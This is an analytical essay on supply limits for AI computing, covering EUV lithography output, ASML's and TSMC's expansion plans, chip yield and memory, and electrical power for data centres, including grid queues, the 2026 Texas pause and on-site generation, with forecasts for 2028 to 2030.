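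The speed of the machines matters most. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and that the model due in early 2027 is rated at 260. Machines in working factories run slower than their ratings because difficult layers need more light and some of the machines are years old, so a fleet average of 230 is unlikely. But Patel says he ignores improvements in speed to keep his calculation simple, and those improvements are a large part of ASML's plans. His estimate of 200 gigawatts assumes 700 machines running at 75 wafers an hour, so faster machines could support considerably more.

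The figure could fall almost as easily if AI gets only part of the machine time. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers also need EUV, and Patel expects them to keep using some of the capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt of AI computing capacity a week by 2030, which would take about 180 machines, or a quarter of the total.

Even if 200 gigawatts is about right, that limit is far above today's production and ten times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected America to add in 2026. The machines installed by early 2026 could support 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they worked only on AI, well above the rough estimate of 28 gigawatts for packaging. Patel agrees that factory space is the tighter limit in 2026 and 2027. Reaching 200 gigawatts would also require new factories to produce about 920,000 3 nm wafers and 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month.

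A limit stated in gigawatts also doesn't fix the amount of computation. If a later chip did the same work with half the power, using a gigawatt would take twice as many chips and wafers, but the lithography machines could still produce as much computing capacity as before. For AI training, the useful measure is computation per wafer, which depends partly on chip design.

### Why EUV machines take so long to make

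An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin. Two pulses shape each drop, and a third heats it until it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto the chip's mask and from there onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, and each has to stay in position to within about a nanometre, because a small error in any layer can ruin the wafer.

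Few companies can make these parts. A subsidiary of ASML in San Diego makes the light source, and another site in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel counts about 18 in each machine and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and one defect or a slight error in its curve makes it useless. ASML and its main suppliers also depend on thousands of smaller suppliers.

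ASML's dependence on Zeiss limits which machines it can sell. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors that an older model would be practically sold out by the end of 2026 because it uses a particular Zeiss optical part that will no longer be available. Assembly adds further delay. ASML builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several aircraft, and then rebuilds and tests it again, which takes many months.

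Patel blames suppliers' caution as much as the difficulty of expanding production. Chip suppliers have been through several booms that ended badly, so each company plans for a little less growth than its customers predict. These reductions add up as a forecast passes from an AI laboratory through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to a mirror maker, which ends up planning for much less growth than the laboratory expected. ASML also can't expand faster than its slowest supplier.

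### ASML's plans against Patel's forecast

Patel said in March 2026 that ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML (2026) announced plans that could bring its output to that level in 2028.

| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's deliveries and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | 44 |
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
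| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | not given | about 110, under study |
| 2030 | just over 100 | not announced |

ASML says it can reach these numbers in its existing buildings. In October it added that this output would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to exceed 110 machines in 2028 (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Patel therefore seems to have been about two years too pessimistic about annual output.

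The difference has little effect on his conclusion, which depends on the total number of machines in use. If ASML delivered 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world would have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030, compared with his 700. Faster machines would add more capacity. Dassen told investors that 30% more machines in 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because newer models will replace slower ones in the mix. ASML also sells upgrades for customers' existing machines.

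ASML's figures are plans, and the 2028 target still depends on its suppliers. But ASML has met rising targets so far, and 65 machines in 2026 would be almost 50% more than it shipped in 2025. Because this limit has changed so much within a few months, it is a poor basis for an exact forecast of 2030.

### What unlimited design talent could change

If chipmakers had as many brilliant engineers as they wanted but no new buildings, they could raise output in several ways, most of which would work only once.

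#### Yield

A higher yield means more working chips from the same wafers. Packaging has almost nothing left to gain, because TSMC already gets yields above 98% on its largest CoWoS packages in volume production. Processor lines could gain more. Perfect yield would increase output by 25% on a line that now yields 80%, and by two-thirds on one that yields 60%. Raising yields would still require trial wafers.

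#### Smaller dies

A defect ruins less silicon when it lands on a small die. A common approximation for yield is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. With an invented rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of one full reticle (8.6 square centimetres) has a yield of 42%, and a die half that size has a yield of 65%. The same wafer therefore provides about 50% more working silicon with the smaller dies.

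The practical gain is smaller, because designers already include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones. Splitting a processor also makes its parts communicate over slower connections. According to Patel, data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Engineers can recover most of the speed by putting the smaller dies in one package, but packaging is also in short supply.

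#### Faster use of existing machines

ASML (2026) said in a video interview about its second-quarter results that many of its upgrades are now mostly software, so they raise a machine's output with little interruption. Automated engineers could write more of these upgrades, or schedule wafers so that expensive machines are never idle. Making 700 EUV machines 20% faster would have the same effect as adding 140, which is more than ASML hopes to build in 2028. This is probably the most valuable thing design talent could do for lithography, but it would help only if the other machines in the factory could keep up, and only in years when lithography was the bottleneck.

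TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. Better planning could speed up such conversions between similar processes, but it could not quickly turn a processor factory into a memory factory, because the two need different machines.

#### Older production lines

TSMC still earned 10% of its wafer revenue from 7 nm in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% from 3 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Factories can print 7 nm chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with an older kind of light. Patel's interviewer suggested using 7 nm production lines for AI, pointing out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B100, which came two accelerator generations later and uses a newer process, performs only about three times as many, by the interviewer's comparison.

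Patel replied that the gap is much larger, because a big model runs on many chips at once and the newer systems move data between them far faster. At 100 tokens a second, Blackwell systems are about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper systems on two large open models.

But that example partly supports the interviewer's point. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so nearly all of the twentyfold gain came from design. With unlimited design talent, a company could build a new 7 nm accelerator with many of the same improvements. Patel accepts that some would carry over, but not all. Such a chip would use more electricity for the same work and need at least as much HBM and packaging as a better one. Older production lines would therefore help if processor wafers were the only shortage, but they would add very little while memory was also scarce.

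#### Moving wafers from phones to AI

High-performance computing, which includes AI, provided 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, giving every phone wafer to high-performance computing would increase its capacity by about 31%. In earlier years AI could expand by taking capacity from phones and PCs, but Patel says this is now mostly over, with Nvidia already TSMC's largest customer.

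Memory has more capacity that could shift to AI, because consumer devices still account for over half of demand. High prices are already causing this shift. In March, Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly among cheaper models. Cheaper phones contain less memory, so this frees less capacity than the fall in sales suggests. Converting that capacity to HBM then reduces the number of bits it produces by two-thirds or more.

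Designers could avoid that loss by building accelerators that use standard DRAM. Each memory wafer would then yield three or four times as many bits, and the accelerators would suit AI agents that work for hours with nobody waiting. Patel doubts that many customers would buy this slower service, since the most valuable tasks are usually urgent too. His objection is weaker for automated research, where a laboratory might accept slower researchers to get many more of them. But slow memory would also leave much of the processor idle, which would waste the 3 nm wafers.

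#### How much this adds up to

Optimistically, better yield could raise the output of AI processors by 25%, wafers reassigned from phones by 31% and faster machines by 20%. Multiplied together, these gains would roughly double output, which is slightly less than one year's growth at the 2.3-fold annual rate that Epoch AI expected for installed AI chips. The gains could not be repeated, because yield cannot exceed 100% and the phone wafers can be reassigned only once.

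After that, more output would need more factory space. A clean room has to keep out nearly all dust, and Patel says its air changes completely every three seconds. Elon Musk's planned Terafab will test how fast a newcomer can build one and learn to use it. Musk aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he calls the schedule very uncertain. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room within a year or two but could not develop a manufacturing process quickly, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung have learned theirs over decades. Very capable AI engineers might work out part of such a process by reasoning, but they would have to learn the rest by running trial wafers.

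New kinds of chips or machines could change this calculation more radically. Memory makers plan to build DRAM cells in vertical layers by the end of the decade or soon after, which would store far more bits for each EUV pass, but they would first have to replace many of the machines in their factories. Several companies are trying to produce lithography light with particle accelerators. Patel thinks there is a very low chance that anything simple enough to replace EUV in large volumes will do so by 2030.

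### What prices and long contracts could add

The best argument against a fixed limit is that the scarce machines cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel estimates that making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 3.5 EUV machines, which cost $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and its customers passed on the whole increase, the data centre would cost only 2.4% more. AI companies could therefore easily afford to pay suppliers to expand.

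ASML has raised its prices only in line with improvements in its machines. It has now agreed new terms with its main customers, which will begin to take effect in 2027 and apply fully from 2028. Patel suggests an investor could pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines two years later. He doubts ASML would accept, but the offer would at least show it how much customers value extra output.

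Long contracts may matter more than prices, because they reduce the risk that a new factory will open just as demand falls. Chipmakers are signing multi-year agreements with their own customers, which has given them the confidence to order machines early. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers have asked about 2029 and 2030. When ASML raised its targets in July, the analyst Marc Hesselink wrote that easing the lithography shortage would help the whole equipment industry, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026).

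TSMC is also spending more. It has kept its 2026 budget for new plant and equipment at $60 billion to $64 billion and says it will spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027, while UBS expects $90 billion.

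This is strong evidence that supply responds to demand, and it weakens any forecast that uses today's production plans as a ceiling for 2030. But the response is slow. Suppliers can buy packaging equipment within a year and upgrade existing machines sooner, but a wafer or memory factory ordered in late 2026 will do little for AI before 2029. Suppliers also remember earlier busts and want evidence that customers will use what they order. Wei said TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check how far cloud companies had got with their data centres and whether the sites would have enough electricity, and that the teams' reports were positive.

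## Electrical power: from the power station to the data centre

TSMC asked about electricity because a finished accelerator can't run until a data centre has power for it. The largest AI sites can now draw more power than the city of San Diego, and the power plants, transformers and permits they need can each take years. Researchers disagree about whether power already limits AI more than chip supply does. Some of the delays are physical, while others come from rules that governments could change.

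### From gigawatts to FLOP

Nvidia's H100 accelerator uses up to 700 watts. Epoch AI puts the total at 1,700 watts after adding each chip's share of other processors, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. One gigawatt can therefore run about 590,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, they perform the following computation in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

590,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = about 2 × 10^27 FLOP

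Newer chips each use more power but do more computation per watt. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW for 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. That is 3,000 watts per chip, so a gigawatt runs only about 330,000 chips.

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100 equivalents. Its *AI data centers updates* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 equivalents. According to its *AI data centers*, that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the site in Tennessee that xAI developed. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.16 million H100 equivalents, and its computing hardware has 946 megawatts of power. With another 40% for cooling and other overheads, the site gets about 880,000 H100 equivalents from each gigawatt, or 3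 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is about one and a half times the H100 figure. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could roughly double either result.

The power that frontier training needs depends on three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI reports that training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year. It assumes that hardware efficiency will rise 1.33- to 1.52-fold a year and that training runs will get 1.1 to 1.2 times longer each year. The power needed for a training run would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025.

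Faster design work would increase the power needed for a training run, because the best length for a run gets shorter as algorithms improve faster. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would take 6 GW. That estimate assumes the run lasts roughly seven months, about three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days. If the best length fell to six weeks, the same computation would take about 30 GW. A developer without that much power would have to do less computation in each run.

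### How much power AI uses now

The largest AI data centre is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 is second, and OpenAI's Abilene site is third with 824 megawatts. These figures leave out cooling, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

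Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, which implies that computation per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for AI hardware.

The world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Gartner (2026) expects data centres of every kind to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, with AI servers using 31% of the total. The total is equivalent to an average demand of 64 GW, about half of the 132 GW peak that Gartner forecasts for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. American data centres use 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

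### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Forecasters agree that demand for power will grow quickly but disagree about when. The highest figure for a single cluster comes from Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who extrapolated past growth in AI supercomputers to 2030. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the study concluded that developers could probably get the chips and money for such machines but might not get the power. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) asks the US government to speed up construction, so the company had a reason to stress how much power it would need.

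| Forecast | One training run or cluster | All AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | at least 50 GW by 2028 |
| EPRI | 1 to 2 GW in 2028, over 4 GW in 2030 | more than 50 GW by 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 9 GW in 2030 | not given |

Anthropic's total of 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2028 looks reachable. If the country had half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would need to add about 12 GW a year to get there. According to Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, companies were building over 23 GW of data centres worldwide in September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. Not all of that is for AI, and Patel's forecast of 20 GW of American additions in 2026 alone looks high.

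Anthropic's forecast that a single run would use 5 GW looks less likely. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, has 2.3 GW for computing, less than half that amount. A developer could still reach 5 GW by combining sites, or with a project that Epoch AI leaves out because construction has not started. The largest site would pass 9 GW during 2029 if the ten-month doubling continued, or around the end of 2030 at the slower pace that current plans imply.

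### Why new power takes years

American electricity use barely grew for about two decades, so utilities had little need to add power quickly. The country has about 1,300 GW of installed generating capacity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But grid operators have to plan for the hours of highest demand, when some plants produce little. PJM, the largest American grid, counts a gigawatt of nuclear capacity as 0.95 GW for this purpose, gas as 0.78, onshore wind as 0.34 and solar as 0.13. A data centre that needs 1 GW during those hours would require about 1.3 GW of gas plant, or 7.7 GW of solar panels without batteries. CSIS calculates that, by this measure, American capacity has not grown since 2010, because wind and solar replaced coal.

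Gas is the main choice for new power. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but CSIS reported in 2025 that the main turbine manufacturers had filled their order books beyond 2028. It concluded that a plant using a turbine ordered then would probably not run before 2030. Nuclear power will take longer to add much. Owners are restarting a few closed reactors, including an 835-megawatt unit at Three Mile Island due back in 2028, but CSIS does not expect new, smaller reactors to contribute much before the mid-2030s. Utilities are also keeping old coal plants open, so new plants can serve data centres instead of replacing coal.

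The electricity then has to reach the site, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that this is the real problem.

| Step | Typical time | Main cause of delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine, from order to running plant | about five years for a 2025 order | physical | CSIS |
| Solar plant | under two years to build | physical | Epoch AI |
| Transformers and circuit breakers | two to three years | physical | Epoch AI, Anthropic |
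| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months (median, 2023) | rules, design work and construction | Works in Progress |
| Grid supply for a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to seven years | rules, design work and construction | CSIS |
| New transmission line | about ten years | mostly legal | Epoch AI, Anthropic |
| Federal environmental review | often several years | legal | Anthropic |

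Some of these steps can overlap, but most permits have to come before construction. Anthropic expects a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build, so a site opening in 2028 would need its approvals by 2026. In China, construction permits typically take three to six months. China added more than 400 GW of power in a single year, while the United States added several dozen GW. A country with different rules and its own suppliers can therefore manufacture and build much faster than the United States does.

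Patel calls the labour needed to build data centres a very large constraint, though not the main one. His interviewer recalled that the Abilene site had about 5,000 workers at its peak. With the same number of workers per gigawatt, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Builders can reduce the work on site by ordering whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network connections already fitted. Faster design would help with this change, but factories would still have to make the rows.

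### The queue for a grid connection

Before connecting a new power plant or large data centre, engineers simulate how it would change the flow of electricity at times of peak demand. If the project would overload a line or transformer, the utility estimates the cost of an upgrade and the developer decides whether to go ahead. Most grid operators take requests in order of arrival, so an important project can wait for years behind one that may never be built.

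Many of the requests are speculative. Developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project to see which offers the best terms. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may not be built, and engineers then have to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue. Works in Progress describes one wind farm whose bill for upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running.

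The studies are one of the few steps in getting power that instant design could remove. For agreements signed in 2023, the median project took 34 months from first request to agreement. Removing those months would cut the 55-month wait for a connection to about 21 months, so projects would connect 2.6 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because developers also use some of that time to arrange money and land. Faster design work could also lengthen the queue by making speculative requests easier to prepare.

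Works in Progress therefore recommends that grid operators change the rules, for instance by auctioning places in a faster queue. Developers with promising projects would outbid those with vague plans, so operators would study the promising projects first. This would help the best projects immediately, but they would still have to wait for any new lines they needed.

### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the easiest places in America to build data centres. CSIS praised its quick grid connections, and Patel said in March 2026 that developers could avoid much of the red tape by building there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection, and to connect no more until the audit was finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

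By then, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. That was more than five times the state's record demand and more than twice the 225 GW that ERCOT (2025) had reported in December. After Abbott's order, ERCOT postponed its first group study of large users and stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reported that on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

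The regulator began issuing permits again in mid-November. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT has to report its findings by 10 December.

Most of the 474 GW requested may never be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in the second, and excluded 302 GW from the first study. The top tier alone is more than twice the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, though not all of those 66 GW are for AI.

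But Texans of both parties have fought data-centre projects over water, pollution and grid reliability, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on 3 November and takes office in January, had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. CSIS had expected Texas and Virginia to have about a third of American data-centre capacity in 2030, so a long pause in Texas would affect the whole country. Faster engineering could answer the auditors' questions sooner, but it would not make residents more willing to live beside a data centre.

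### Power plants on site

Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, which engineers call behind-the-meter power. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI later built a gigawatt-scale plant in neighbouring Mississippi when Tennessee could not supply more power in time.

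Other companies have followed. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter power in 2026. Google is installing 930 MW of turbines based on aircraft engines at one site with no grid connection, and 900 MW of fuel cells at another. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses, of several GW each, plan to run their own power systems without the grid.

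This widens the choice of equipment. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but Patel's firm tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment, including makers of truck and ship engines. He expects several of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, predict that behind-the-meter data centres will exceed 40 GW by 2028 and make up more than half of each year's new capacity. They work with Patel, so their forecast is not independent support for his view.

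On-site plants usually cost more to run than grid power and are less reliable, so their owners need spare capacity. A gigawatt of computing hardware needs about 1.25 GW of electricity, including losses and cooling, or about 1.5 GW of generating equipment with a 20% reserve. Gas plants also need pipelines and air-pollution permits. The August order may not apply to Texas sites that stay off ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), but the September order delayed their permits too.

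### Using the grid outside its peak hours

Power companies build the grid to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Patel thinks batteries, or gas plants that run only at peak times, could make 20% of the American grid available to data centres. That would be about 200 GW, four times what Anthropic expects American AI to need in 2028.

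CSIS says the country has effectively no spare capacity, but it and Patel can both be right. CSIS counts what is available at the hours of highest demand, and Patel counts what is available the rest of the time. A data centre could use the capacity Patel counts only if it could do without the grid for those few hours of highest demand.

A training run can probably tolerate occasional power cuts. If a site shut down for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1.1% of its computing time, and the developer could save the model and resume later. People using AI during a shutdown would notice slower and less reliable service, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out. A 2025 Texas law already allows the state's grid operator to cut off data centres in emergencies, as O'Donovan describes in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*.

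Batteries can cover the same hours without interrupting anyone. Texas had almost none on its grid in 2020 and could draw 8.6 GW from them by October 2025. Batteries also make solar power more useful by storing it for the evening. The United States installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, and solar farms need no turbines or gas pipelines.

Rules also slow this route down. A power plant can often connect sooner if its owner agrees to have its output cut at peak times, because it does not have to wait for every grid upgrade. This is the normal arrangement in Texas. Elsewhere, plants that accept it lose the payments for guaranteed supply, and across American grids 87% of requested capacity is for the slower, guaranteed connection. Patel admits that the regulation needed to free his 200 GW would not be easy.

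Of the ways around limits on electrical power, moving computing work between regions from hour to hour would benefit most from fast design. Automated engineers could write the software, and the data centres, lines and power plants it would use already exist.

### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get 5 GW in one place might get 1 GW in each of five places. The sites would split each training batch, as the chips within one site do, and exchange results after every step.

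A training run could be spread across distant data centres and still complete many steps. Epoch AI's 2024 study considered sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where synchronising takes two trips around the loop, or about 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could have about 240 million training steps.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one exchange through a single network switch of the time would take about 5 seconds, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can add switches and fibres, which cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, about 80 to 400 times as fast as the single switch. These would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, so the network would probably not be the main obstacle.

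Developers have already synchronised training between sites 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. In 2025 Epoch AI described how a 10 GW run might use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Using many sites gets round a local shortage of power lines or generation, but it does not reduce the total power the run needs, and each site still has to get its own permits and equipment.

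### Building abroad and in space

Data centres are being built faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, according to Patel, although more than 70% of AI data centres are still in the United States. The Persian Gulf has also attracted investment, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt that investment.

China has enough power to scale AI but not enough chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2,100 watts each. Colossus 2 uses about 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent, including overheads. A Chinese developer using chips like Huawei's therefore needs nearly twice as much electricity for the same computation, but this matters less because China can add power so quickly.

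Elon Musk favours data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and no neighbours object. Patel does not expect them to make sense this decade. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation. Often they just need to be unplugged and reconnected, but sometimes they have to go back to the manufacturer. So a company would have to test its chips on Earth, take the machines apart, launch them and start them again. If this took six months, the chips would lose a tenth of a five-year working life. They would also have to exchange data over laser links between satellites, which cost more than cables in a building. Most importantly, a data centre in space would need the same scarce chips as one on the ground.

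### Can AI companies simply pay more?

Patel mainly argues that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so AI companies can afford almost any kind of power. He puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. Epoch AI gave an electricity price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for American data centres in 2024. At that price, 1,700 watts costs about 15 cents an hour, or 11% of Patel's total. If the price of electricity doubled, the computing would cost 11% more.

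The cost of building power plants gives a similar answer. An efficient large gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500 for generating equipment they can get sooner. Each gigawatt of computing hardware needs 1.5 GW of this equipment, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3 billion, which adds 6% to his $50 billion figure for the data centre.

Patel puts the price of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. At that price, the more expensive generators would recover their extra $3 billion if they brought the site into service just under four months earlier, ignoring differences in fuel and maintenance. A seven-year wait in Northern Virginia would cost far more than the extra $3 billion.

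Electricity will probably become a larger part of the cost. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected computation per dollar to double every two years, but computation per watt to double only every three. After six years, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing capacity, and each unit of capacity would need a quarter as much power. Each dollar of chips would therefore need twice as much power, which would add about 40% to the cost of the chips instead of 20%. Companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars on a site could still pay this if they expected enough revenue from the models.

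The argument about price is therefore strong. But paying more cannot get a transformer built in a month or remove the need for a permit. It may move one company to the front of a manufacturer's queue, but only by pushing another back. Paying more adds to the total supply of power when it leads manufacturers to expand or makes less efficient equipment worth using.

### Does power limit AI now?

CSIS calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. In 2025 it wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. Developers were choosing sites by how soon they could get electricity rather than by its price. Gartner also said in June 2026 that power was limiting AI capacity. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit AI would reach, but by December 2025 it was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most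 people thought.

Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the bottleneck but argues that America isn't short of it, because so much capacity goes unused outside peak hours. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, an economist at University College Dublin, makes a similar point in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, blaming local bottlenecks that appear when companies build large data centres quickly more than a worldwide lack of electricity. Local bottlenecks explain how developers can wait years in Virginia while about 20 GW opens elsewhere.

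Patel says chips are the main shortage, and rental prices partly support this. AI laboratories have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, well above the $1.40 they cost to provide. If companies had plenty of new chips and lacked only power, they would switch off old H100s and use the electricity for chips that do more with it, and the rental price of H100s should fall. But a rented H100 comes with a building and a power supply, so a shortage of either would also raise its price. The high prices are therefore stronger evidence against a surplus of new chips than against a shortage of power.

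Patel's case is most convincing for the next two years or so, because companies are already buying gigawatts of on-site generation, but it is weaker for 2030. If factories made the 200 GW of AI chips a year that he thinks possible by then, and 70% went to the United States, the country would need about 210 GW of new generating equipment each year for AI alone, several times what it now adds for all purposes. The three main turbine makers could supply about 60 GW a year worldwide, according to his interviewer, and Patel expects the other gas technologies to provide hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade. At that rate of chip production, AI would use up hundreds of gigawatts within a few years, and suppliers would have to keep expanding or free up large parts of the existing grid.

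## Which limit binds first, and when

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacture | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, most likely 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
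| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would bind first, followed by chips. That order is uncertain because the ranges for power, chips and data overlap. The projected size of the run has held up better. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times as large, would come less than four years after Grok 4's release in 2025.

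### How the ranking has fared

Epoch AI's forecast for power was much too low. Epoch expected American data centres to grow about 15% a year and to have about 30 GW available for AI by 2030, and thought one developer might use 8 GW of that for a single run. By the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres already had about 30 GW, and over 70% of them were in the United States by Patel's count. The United States therefore had roughly two-thirds of the expected capacity five years early.

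Chip supply has also grown quickly. The 2024 study assumed that one developer could use 100 million H100 equivalents for a training run in 2030. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that total keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will reach about 1.3 billion by the end of 2030, and the training run would use 8% of it.

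The main bottleneck has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. High-bandwidth memory came next and stayed scarce through 2025. Patel's interviewer names power as the bottleneck of 2025, and Patel agrees that power and data centres held AI back for a time before chips became the main problem again. Both accounts could be right, since some companies may have lacked chips in the same year that others lacked sites for the chips they had.

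Processors became scarce later because AI had used such a small share of the supply. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI. They could get more dies by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will soon be much harder, because by Patel's figures Nvidia alone will use more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027. He expects factory space to run short first, then lithography machines from 2028 or 2029.

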